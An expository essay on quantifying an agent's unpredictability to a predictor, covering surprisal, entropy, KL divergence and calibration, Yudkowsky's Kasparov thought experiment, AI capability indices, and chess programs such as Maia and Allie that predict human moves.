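# Measuring how unpredictable one agent is to another

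## What it means for an agent to be unpredictable to a predictor

An agent, whether a person or a machine, is unpredictable to a predictor to the extent that the predictor cannot foresee the agent's actions. The predictor is whoever assigns probabilities to those actions before seeing them. Writers on artificial intelligence have long held that an agent's unpredictability grows with its intelligence, and they usually illustrate this with chess. A club player facing a world champion has little idea of the champion's next move but very little doubt about who will win. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that the more people trust a chess program's strength, the surer they are of the game's outcome and the less sure they are of the program's next move.

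This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who encountered it as a problem in writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection of a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

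Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot be predicting it exactly. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, applied the same reasoning to a machine that improves itself. Such a machine has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could foresee their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cast the argument as a proof by contradiction and suggested, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent.

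That further step is an empirical claim that the proof does not support. The proof rules out only perfect prediction. It is consistent with a weaker player foreseeing nine of a grandmaster's ten moves and missing only the one that wins the game. Yampolskiy acknowledges that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. Finding out whether surprise increases with the gap in ability, and whether it stops increasing beyond some point, requires measuring it in defined units.

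### Unpredictable to whom, and about what

A claim that an agent is unpredictable also needs to specify a predictor, a domain and what the predictor knows. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within a game of chess. Outside the game, the novice can easily contain it, because the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player cannot surprise a human who knows the basic strategies, since the human can also play perfectly.

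According to Yudkowsky, a program may baffle humans by searching a part of the strategy space that they handle badly, even though it is less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If that is right, surprise alone cannot establish that the surprising party is smarter.

A claim that an agent is unpredictable must also specify the predictor's time and information. One reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's computation by hand and get every move right, but conceded that this would take impractically long. The entry's principle applies to predictors who must finish before the move is due, and the entry specifies prediction without machine aid. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also limits the predictors. It takes a family of them with a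 fixed budget of computing power, data or parameters, and defines unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any member can achieve. Adding predictors to the family can lower this number but never raise it. If the family contains every computable function and the agent's behaviour involves no randomness, the number is zero.

What the predictor is trying to foresee makes just as much difference. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot tell whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, yet is confident that it will end up at the airport. It takes knowledge of the friend's goal and of the friend's competence to say so, and almost no knowledge of the streets. (A passenger with a map would foresee many more of the turns without being any better a driver, so information can close the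 gap in prediction while the gap in skill stays where it was.)

The formal definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concerns results, such as whether a task succeeds, rather than the actions that lead to them. The paper's main example compares six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend only on how winding the road is, so a simple curve with that one variable predicts them well. Another's depend only on fog. Predicting the failures of two others requires both variables, and for the last two neither variable helps much. The systems therefore differ greatly in predictability despite performing equally well on average. A system that always fails is as predictable in this sense as one that always succeeds, so being able to predict a system's results confidently doesn't show that the system is skilled.

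### The measures

Suppose that in some situation the agent takes action *a* with probability p(a), and that the predictor gave that action probability q(a). The predictor's surprise at seeing *a*, which information theorists call surprisal, is

surprise = −log₂ q(a)

in bits. An action that the predictor gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one at a quarter costs 2, and one at a thousandth costs almost 10. Averaging over the agent's actions, each weighted by how often the agent takes it, gives the cross-entropy:

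cross-entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a)

Part of this average is the agent's own doing. An agent that picks at random will surprise anybody, and the unavoidable part is the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

What remains is the excess surprise, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part that a better predictor could remove:

excess surprise = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

The three fit together exactly. Since −log₂ q(a) equals −log₂ p(a) + log₂ [p(a)/q(a)], averaging both sides over the agent's actions yields

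cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the agent's. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible predictor has an average surprise of 0.88 bits per toss, all of it entropy. A predictor that assigns heads a 50% chance averages 1 bit, of which 0.12 is excess. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, as a deterministic chess program does, the entropy is zero and all the surprise is excess. This is another form of the objection about working through Deep Blue on paper.

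Yampolskiy proposed measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the distance between the predictor's beliefs before and after an observation. This can differ from surprisal, the negative log of the probability the predictor gave to the outcome. Each roll of a die known to be fair has 2.58 bits of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise about the die, because the predictor learns nothing about the die from the roll.

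Two simpler measures ignore the logarithm. The agreement rate is the share of decisions at which the predictor's first choice is the action that the agent took. It requires no probabilities, only a best guess, which explains much of its appeal. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on which decisions go into the count. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* makes this the main principle of a statistical model of chess players: a match on a move that clearly stands out means much less than a match among many nearly equal moves. Overlap is the probability that predictor and agent place on the same actions:

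overlap = Σ min[p(a), q(a)] = 1 − ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The subtracted term is the total variation distance. Overlap ranges from 0, when the two distributions have no action in common, to 1, when they are identical.

A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives probability x happen a fraction x of the time. This is a surprisingly weak requirement. In Arbital's example, Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a predictor who gives each of them 5% is certain to be calibrated without having said anything about chess. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) raised the case of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, for which a 50–50 forecast is also calibrated. That forecast's excess surprise is 0.92 bits per toss, close to the worst possible for an even forecast of a coin. A well-known thought experiment about Kasparov relies on uninformative calibrated guesses like these.

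These measures can disagree about which of two predictors is better. Suppose a player would always make the same move in each of ten chess positions. Predictor 1 ranks the player's move first in six positions, with a probability of 0.5, and gives it a probability of 0.001 in the other four. Predictor 2 ranks the player's move first in five positions, with a probability of 0.4, and second in the other five, with a probability of 0.3.

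| | Agreement rate | Average surprise | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 60% | 4.59 bits | 0.30 |
| Predictor 2 | 50% | 1.53 bits | 0.35 |

Predictor 1 understands the player better by agreement rate but does far worse by surprise, mainly because its four misses add almost 40 bits, at 9.97 bits each, while its six hits add only 6 bits, at 1 bit each. To match Predictor 2, it would have had to give those four moves a probability of about 0.2 each. Predictor 1 is also badly calibrated. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so it could have given a probability of 0.001 to at most about 350 moves across the ten positions. If those probabilities were accurate, the expected number of such moves played would be at most about 0.35, but the player made four.

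Both rankings are reasonable, since somebody who has to prepare a single reply to the expected move should prefer Predictor 1, while somebody who has to be ready for any move should prefer Predictor 2. But the average surprise is unreliable when the agent is far beyond the predictor's understanding. If Predictor 1 had given the four moves a probability of 0.01, its average would have been 3.26 bits; at 0.0001 it would have been 5.92. The agreement rate would have been 60% in both cases. With a probability of zero, the average becomes infinite. A commenter under *Expected Creative Surprises* expected this to happen with a vastly superior AI, because its options would include some that humans cannot conceive of and so cannot give any probability.

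Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a related situation, in which the agent wins by using facts that the observer lacks. In his example, an 11th-century householder would not recognise an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, even after seeing a sketch of it. If an agent is uncontainable in this sense, its unpredictability in bits mostly reflects how much probability the predictor reserved for "something else".

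### Measuring the gap separately

To test whether surprise grows with the capability gap, we have to measure the gap independently of surprise. Otherwise the claim would be true by definition. In chess, we can use Elo ratings, which depend only on game results and not on how odd the stronger player's moves looked to the weaker one. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead therefore gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

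For AI models the nearest equivalent comes from benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on one scale by fitting

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for each benchmark, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The form is close to Elo's, with tests in the place of opponents. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, now publishes a rescaled version of the index that combines 41 benchmarks.

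On that index, Epoch AI scores Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, at 115 and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, at 162. The gap is 46 points before rounding, nearly twice the gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is known only roughly, because the small model's 90% confidence interval runs from 104 to 121. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the summer of 2026, are 1.4 points apart and their intervals overlap almost completely, so pairs like that are no use for testing whether surprise tracks capability.

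A single number also hides differences between domains. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no one number captures a model's capabilities, and they found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one. The problem is worse when the scale includes humans. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places groups of people, from average humans to committees of domain experts, alongside AI models on four separate skills. As of late August 2026, the leading models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while experts still led on abstract puzzles. A human predictor can therefore be more capable than an AI agent in one domain and less capable in another. These estimates are fragile, since only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have data, and four of the ten runs of the model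 placed the human groups somewhat differently.

### Three tests for a measure

We can ask three questions about any proposed measure of unpredictability. The first is whether it rises with the gap between agent and predictor. To test this cleanly, we can keep the predictor fixed and have it predict increasingly strong agents in the same domain. If the stronger agents also differ in style or training, a rise is only suggestive, because an unfamiliar agent can be hard to predict at any level of skill.

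A measure of unpredictability should stay low for agents that are merely random, but plain surprise does not. If an opponent picks uniformly among 20 legal moves, even the best predictor averages 4.32 bits of surprise per move. As a commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* noticed, this case resembles Vingean uncertainty, since the predictor can foresee the result but not the moves, except that here the predictor wins. Excess surprise is correctly zero in this case, but calculating it requires the agent's own probabilities. Researchers can often read these directly from a language model or estimate them by giving it the same prompt many times. Repeated sampling is rarely possible with a human grandmaster, who reaches most positions only once.

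Surprise and agreement seem computable even when the agent is stronger than everyone measuring it, since they require only a forecast and a record of what the agent did. Measures that depend on judging the agent's choices are harder to compute. Optimization power, the improbability of a result under some baseline process, requires somebody to rank the results. Regan's principle requires a chess engine good enough to identify which moves were nearly equal, and no such engine exists for an agent better than every available engine.

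## The Kasparov thought experiment, where equal surprise hides unequal strength

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes two chess opponents who are equally hard for him to predict, although one is far stronger than the other. Yudkowsky, who plays perhaps two games a year, cannot say what Garry Kasparov would play in a given position, but he has some expectations. Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than to push the pawn in front of his king's knight two squares. He will not allow checkmate on the next move. He probably won't leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, though he might be making a sacrifice whose point Yudkowsky has missed.

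Yudkowsky turns these hunches into a probability for every legal move. He assumes the probabilities are calibrated, though he admits this may be unlikely. A computer player he calls RYK, for Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he assigns the same probabilities to RYK's move as to Kasparov's. Yet Kasparov would crush him, and he would easily beat RYK. RYK's moves are based only on Yudkowsky's chess knowledge, and they are worse than his because he always plays the best move he sees, while RYK plays it only occasionally.

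An improbable move is therefore probably a blunder if RYK plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, it probably has a purpose that the weak player overlooked. Yudkowsky can hold both beliefs only because he cannot work out everything his forecasts imply. The moves determine the result, so anyone able to multiply the forecasts through to the end of the game would expect an easy win against both opponents. Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov will win comes from something other than these forecasts, such as Kasparov's record.

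### Why surprise cannot separate the two opponents

Take all the probabilities that the weak player assigned over many positions, and let n(x) be the number of moves to which he gave probability x. If he is calibrated, the opponent played x · n(x) of those moves. Each cost him −log₂ x bits, so

total surprise = Σ x · n(x) · (−log₂ x)

where the sum runs over all the probabilities he used. Now consider the entropy of his own forecasts, which is the surprise he expects before seeing the move. A move with probability x contributes −x log₂ x to it, and there are n(x) such moves, so the total entropy is the same sum. Hence, for a calibrated predictor,

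average surprise = average entropy of the predictor's own forecasts.

The right-hand side does not depend on who is moving. A quiz in Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the equality. One person gives 90% to each of ten yes-or-no answers and gets one wrong, for a total surprise of 4.69 bits. Another gives 80% to each and gets two wrong, for 7.22 bits. Each total equals the surprise that person should have expected from their stated confidence.

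Readers who commented on the essay disputed this notion of calibration. One called it facile to count a forecast of 1/37 for each of 37 legal moves as calibrated. Such a forecast gives 5.21 bits of surprise per move whether the player is Kasparov, RYK or a beginner. A reader also pointed out that a tiny change in the forecast can change whether it counts as calibrated. For the coin that lands heads 99% of the time, a 50/50 forecast passes, but a forecast of 49.9% heads and 50.1% tails fails badly, because the events labelled 49.9% happen 99% of the time. Another reader proposed calling a predictor calibrated when its average surprise matches the entropy of its forecast, which makes the near-even forecast wrong by only about 0.003 bits. The first objector replied that many poor forecasts pass this test too. For example, if three outcomes occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a forecast of 45%,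 45% and 10% passes exactly.

Surprise still does not distinguish the opponents. The first definition implies that they are equally surprising, and the second assumes it. But the weakness of calibration helps with a puzzle about the word "never".

Yudkowsky wrote that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make, such as opening with the knight's pawn. Several readers objected that if Yudkowsky believes Kasparov never plays the move, he should give it zero probability, and then RYK will never play it either. One reader compared his claim to Moore's paradox, in which a speaker asserts something and denies believing it. Reading "never" as "very rarely" removes the contradiction but does not explain why RYK's rare moves are so much worse than Kasparov's.

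The explanation is that calibration applies to whole groups of moves. Suppose that, over many games, the weak player gives 1% to each of a thousand moves. Both opponents will play about ten of them. RYK's ten are a random sample of the thousand, most of which are bad. Kasparov's ten are the ones that work. The weak player gave them all the same probability because he could not tell them apart. (The knight's-pawn opening is an awkward example, since every game starts from the same position and he could check that forecast against Kasparov's published games.)

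The equality also compares surprise and entropy over the same positions, but whole games against RYK and Kasparov would soon reach different ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured a similar drift in language models, which, like RYK, sample from their own forecasts. The models' average surprise at human text stayed flat or fell slightly as a passage went on. When the models continued from their own output, their entropy kept rising, and on prose the larger models drifted about as much as the smaller ones. The proposed cause is that a model occasionally picks a rare word and then has to continue from it. RYK has the same problem after an absurd move, because it has to play on from a position Kasparov would not have reached.

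### What the same 120 bits consist of

Suppose, for simplicity, that the weak player's forecasts are equally uncertain against both opponents, at 3 bits a move, which is the entropy of eight equally likely moves. Over a game of 40 moves, his uncertainty adds up to 120 bits against each opponent.

RYK draws its moves from the forecast itself, so its probabilities and the predictor's are identical. All 120 bits are entropy, and no predictor could do better. If Kasparov always plays the same move in the same position, all 120 bits are excess surprise. (The real Kasparov varied his play, so some of his surprise would be entropy.)

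One game does not reveal the split, because it shows only one move from each position. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty with coins. A calibrated predictor may give heads a 50% chance because a coin is fair, or because it cannot tell a coin biased towards heads from one biased towards tails. Distinguishing these cases requires either two independent tosses of each coin or further assumptions.

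One method trains a model to predict pairs of answers, showing it the first before it predicts the second. If a calibrated predictor already has the agent's true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. In the chess example, after seeing the first choice in a position, the surprise of the second is still 3 bits for RYK but zero for Kasparov. If an agent is partly random, seeing one answer removes only part of the excess surprise. For example, if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land tails 90% of the time, a 50% forecast has an excess surprise of 0.53 bits, and seeing one toss of a coin reduces the surprise of its next toss by an average of 0.32 bits.

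We can estimate the split by putting the agent in the same position again. With eight equally likely moves, RYK would repeat its first choice in about 5 of the 40 positions, while a deterministic Kasparov would repeat his in all 40. Measuring the split precisely takes more data. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a method, but the data it needs grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power of the number of answers collected per question. With 37 legal moves and two answers per position, there are 1,369 possible pairs. The answers must also be independent, and a grandmaster who recognises the position may repeat his earlier move from memory.

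Resampling separates randomness from consistency, but not bad play from good. A frozen version of RYK would draw a move at random from the weak player's forecast the first time it met a position, then always play that move there. It would be deterministic, so all the surprise it causes would count as excess, but it would play no better than the original.

| Opponent | Surprise | Entropy | Excess surprise | Overlap with the forecast | Repeats its move | Result against the weak player |
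|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RYK | 120 bits | 120 bits | 0 | 1 | about 5 in 40 | loses |
| Frozen RYK | 120 bits | 0 | 120 bits | 0.125 | 40 in 40 | loses |
| Deterministic Kasparov | 120 bits | 0 | 120 bits | 0.125 | 40 in 40 | wins |

Only the last column distinguishes frozen RYK from Kasparov.

### Whether predicting a player takes the same skill as playing

Copying a stronger player's predicted moves guarantees equally strong play only if the predictions are exact. A good but imperfect predictor may play much worse than the player it predicts.

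Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built something close to RYK. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes Allie, a neural network trained on 91 million online games to predict human moves given the players' ratings. Its top prediction matched the human's move 55.7% of the time. One version picked its moves at random, using the probabilities Allie predicted for a player of its opponent's strength. Against opponents rated about 2500, this version performed at a rating of 2136, and it scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. If Allie's predictions are calibrated, this version's moves and those of 2500-rated humans are equally surprising under those predictions, despite the 364-point rating gap.

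Another version always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated player and performed at 2260 against the same class of opponent. This suggests that random selection explains only about a third of the shortfall, and that the rest comes from consequences the network failed to predict. When the researchers added a search that ran longer where a human would think longer, Allie performed at 2528. The share of human moves it predicted correctly rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, despite a gain of almost 400 rating points.

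Playing the most likely move can even produce a stronger player than any of those imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on games by players rated up to 1000. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that sampling moves from such a forecast cannot beat the best of the players it imitates, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But when the network almost always chose the most likely move, it played at about 1500. The players made different mistakes, so the most popular move was often better than any one player's choice. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

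Prediction can therefore be enough for good play, but the reverse is not true. Yudkowsky remarks that predicting an opponent's exact moves would require predicting their errors too, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Even a perfect player would often not know which of several winning moves an opponent will choose, and strong chess engines can be bad at predicting human moves.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed a limiting case in which Kasparov supplies the probabilities for his moves and a machine samples from them. If Kasparov were deterministic and knew himself perfectly, he would give each of his moves a probability of one, and the machine would play exactly as he does. If he were unsure what he would do, the machine would occasionally play a move he would have rejected. The machine can therefore be weaker than the player it imitates only if the forecasts are uncertain.

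### Bayesian surprise and the proportionality heuristic

The definition of Bayesian surprise, Yampolskiy's proposed measure of unpredictability, comes from Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. An observer starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h about the world and revises it to P(h | data) after an observation. Then

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | data) log₂ [P(h | data) / P(h)].

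Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of belief in a hypothesis. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, recount Itti and Baldi's example of static on a television. When the static first appears, the viewer revises several beliefs, including the belief that the set is working. After that, each frame is still unpredictable but no longer informative, like another roll of a die known to be fair.

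The amount of Bayesian surprise in a chess game depends on which hypotheses we choose. Suppose the weak player wonders whether his opponent is Kasparov or RYK. Every move has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no move shifts his belief. Over the whole game, he experiences 120 bits of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise.

Suppose instead that he knows who the opponent is, and that his hypotheses are about what that opponent always does in the current position. Against a deterministic Kasparov, he has eight equally likely hypotheses. Each move raises the probability of one hypothesis from one eighth to 1, a surprise of 3 wows, and the total for the game is 120. Against RYK, he already knows the move probabilities, so he learns nothing and the total is zero. With hypotheses of this kind, Bayesian surprise gives the same totals as excess surprise. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay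 defined Bayesian surprise as the divergence between the forecast and Kasparov's actual move probabilities, which is excess surprise. The two are different quantities, although they agree on average if the predictor's starting beliefs are accurate.

A record of forecasts and moves is not enough to calculate Bayesian surprise. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 measures and point out that surprisal depends only on the probability of the observation, whereas Bayesian surprise requires the observer's whole set of beliefs. Bayesian surprise also depends on how readily the observer learns. According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), this is a weakness, because beliefs become harder to change as evidence accumulates. A novice who has already concluded that Kasparov's play is impossible to understand will hardly change any belief after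 another baffling sacrifice. When the capability gap is very large, then, Bayesian surprise could be small because the predictor has no hypothesis that would explain the agent's moves.

Yampolskiy's heuristic that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence has little support. He gives no data or derivation, and refers readers to Yudkowsky for discussion. He observes that the developers of Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system Watson and AlphaZero could not foresee their systems' individual decisions. This shows that there was some surprise, but not how it varied with the difference in intelligence.

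If surprise means surprisal, RYK is a direct counterexample to proportionality. RYK is weaker than the predictor and Kasparov is vastly stronger, yet the predictor's surprisal is 3 bits a move for both. Using excess surprise instead rules out RYK as a counterexample but not frozen RYK, which has as much excess surprise as Kasparov. Proportionality also fails for very strong agents. With 37 legal moves, a predictor can always limit its surprisal to 5.21 bits a move by giving every move the same probability, however strong the opponent becomes. If a predictor's move forecasts imply that the agent will lose, a win by the agent puts a lower bound on the predictor's surprise, but that is much weaker than proportionality.

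Yudkowsky's account of his forecasts also counts against the heuristic. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their skill levels apart. For either player he can only guess the best move, so he would make the same forecast in any given position. If that forecast is calibrated for both, they surprise him equally, however far apart their ratings are.

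## How often chess programs name the move a person plays

Chess websites hold records of over a billion games by players of known strength, so agreement rates are easier to measure in chess than almost anywhere else. Researchers take a position from a human game and check whether the person played a chess program's first choice.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes test sets that later teams reused. The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was about 1525, and sorted them into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They drew 10,000 games from each band, leaving out the fastest formats. They dropped the first ten moves of every game, counting each player's moves separately, because many people play openings from memory, and a program that knows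 the same theory could match those moves without predicting a decision. They also dropped moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may be moving almost at random. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

### Strong engines predict people badly

Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time when limited to search depths of 1 to 15 plies. Searching deeper made it play much better but barely improved its predictions. On the players it predicted best, it matched 39.1% of moves at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, did somewhat better, reaching 46% in its strongest version.

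They then trained nine networks of Leela's type, called Maia, on 12 million human games each, one network per rating band. According to the researchers, 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. The Maia networks learned to predict the move a person would play, not the best move, and their agreement rates ranged from 46% to 52.9%. The lowest rate equals the best result of any engine in the study.

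*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later compared the programs and a successor that replaces the nine networks with one, all on the same test positions.

| Predictor | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
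| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Being much stronger than an agent does not make a program good at predicting it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the engines output the best move they can find rather than the likeliest one. As Tang and colleagues point out, an engine "predicts" a person's move only when the person happens to choose the move it rates best. This also explains why both engines match strong players more often than weak ones.

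In the two Maia rows, the network trained on weaker players agrees less often with the strong group, and the network trained on stronger players agrees less often with the weak group. Some of the loss therefore comes from unfamiliarity with how a group plays rather than from a lack of skill.

Amateurs' mistakes are also partly predictable. The University of Toronto CSSLab, which developed Maia, reports that Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time, even when the mistake loses a queen. If mistakes were random choices among 35 legal moves, a program would predict them only about 3% of the time. Much of what looks like noise in an amateur's play is therefore excess surprise, which a suitable predictor can remove.

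### Perplexity and the newest predictors

Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input and gained almost two percentage points over the best single Maia network. Tang and colleagues also report its perplexity, which is another way of writing average surprise:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise in bits)

A predictor with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 reduced the average perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. The paper labels these figures as bits, but perplexity is a number of equally likely options. In bits, the average surprise fell from about 2.2 to about 2.0 per move. The geometric mean of the probability given to the move actually played rose from about 21% to about 25%.

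Agreement and perplexity don't always rank networks the same way. On players rated up to 1600, the Maia trained on 1100-rated players had the higher agreement rate of the two in the table, but the one trained on 1900-rated players had the lower perplexity, 4.44 against 5.05. The two measures used different test positions, so this comparison is loose. Still, the result resembles the invented example of Predictor 1, which got more first choices right but incurred large penalties for its misses.

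Maia-3 is now the most accurate predictor of human moves, according to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on imitating strong and individual players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia-3 predicted the move the person played in 57.1% of them, compared with 55.9% for Allie with its search, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, reached 53.7%. Maia-2 saw only the current position, while Maia-3 also saw the previous seven. Monroe and colleagues found that these earlier positions substantially improved their network's accuracy, so part of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 comes from the extra information.

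Nobody knows how much further these rates can rise. Tang and colleagues put the maximum far below 100%, because even the same person may choose a different move when a position comes up again. Measuring the maximum would require many choices in the same position, but most positions from real games occur only once.

Tuning a model to one person also improves its predictions, given enough games. *Matilda* reports that tuning the original Maia this way added 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 of the person's games. With about 1,000, the untuned network was often better. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) gained only 0.5% on average by tuning Maia-2 to individual players, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found a gain of about the same size from direct tuning on few games. The second paper did considerably better by starting from a model of similar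 players. A gain of 4 to 5 points is nearly as large as the whole improvement from Maia to Maia-3, and it comes from training on the games of a player whose skill has not changed. A difference of a few points between two agents could therefore easily reflect how much of each agent's play the predictor was trained on.

### What agreement rate to expect

An agreement rate of 50% means little until we know what rate a player of that strength would normally have. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, built a model that answers this by turning an engine's evaluations into a probability for each legal move. They used Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, searching to depth 13. For each move i they calculated δᵢ, the amount by which it is worse than the best move, in units of a pawn. They scaled these differences down in positions where one side was already ahead, since people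 then care less about small losses. Then

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), with all the probabilities adding up to 1

where p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice. The parameters s and c describe the player. A smaller s ("sensitivity") means that the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger c ("consistency") mainly means fewer large mistakes. Regan and Haworth's fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600.

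Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and after scaling, the second is 0.2 pawns worse than the first and the third is a full pawn worse than the first. The formulas give the 2700-rated player a 75% chance of playing the first move, 25% the second and practically zero the third. For the 1600-rated player, the chances are 67%, 30% and 3%. The expected agreement rates are only about 9 points apart, although the weaker player gives away a pawn once in 35 such positions and the stronger one almost never does. An agreement rate counts every miss equally, so the rare large mistakes that lose games barely affect it.

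The expected agreement rate for a set of games is the average of p₀ over all their positions. For games from 2006 to 2009, the model's expected rate was 44.0% for players rated 1600, who actually played Rybka's first choice 42.9% of the time. For players rated 2700, the expected rate was 56.2% and the actual rate was 56.3%.

These figures show how weakly agreement depends on the capability gap. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka played at about 2650 to 2700 at this depth. The strongest group were therefore roughly its equals, yet they chose a different move 44% of the time. Rybka would have scored more than 99% against the weakest group, but the agreement rate was only 13 points lower. (The two groups also reached different positions, so even the 13 points are not purely an effect of skill.)

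Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses the model to investigate cheating. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes painting the faces of a 1,000-sided die with the possible moves, each in proportion to its probability, and rolling the die to see how far results vary by chance. If a player has a 50% chance of playing the program's move in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A player with 120 matches would be 2.8 standard deviations above expectation. Regan then corrects for dependence between successive decisions in a game.

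A model can get the average right and still forecast single moves very badly. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan describes an extension of the model that allowed for moves that look better in a shallow search than they are. On 26,450 positions from games by players rated around 2050, it matched how often they chose the first-ranked move, the second and so on five to ten times as closely as the original model typically did. But in one well-known position it gave a probability of one in 100 million to a rook move that Black had played in 94 of 911 games. That probability corresponds to 26.6 bits of surprise each time the move was played. The original model gave the move 7.5%, or 3.7 bits.

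Regan compares the extended model to a box of stopped watches whose readings may match the spread of finishing times in a race, even though no watch timed a runner. The version in *Time and Difficulty* still has a parameter for this effect, but Regan keeps it within tight limits.

### Obvious moves and tied moves

Most competent players find a move that is clearly best. When five moves are equally good, Regan and Haworth's model gives each about a 20% chance of being played, regardless of the player's strength. The mix of positions can therefore have a larger effect than skill on how often a program names the player's move.

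Two perfect players who choose at random among equally good moves would agree 84% of the time in a set where 80% of positions have one good move and 20% have five. If the proportions were reversed, they would agree 36% of the time, though they are equally capable in both cases. A much weaker player who finds the only good move in nine out of ten positions that have just one would match a perfect player at least 72% of the time in the first set, twice the rate of the two perfect players in the second.

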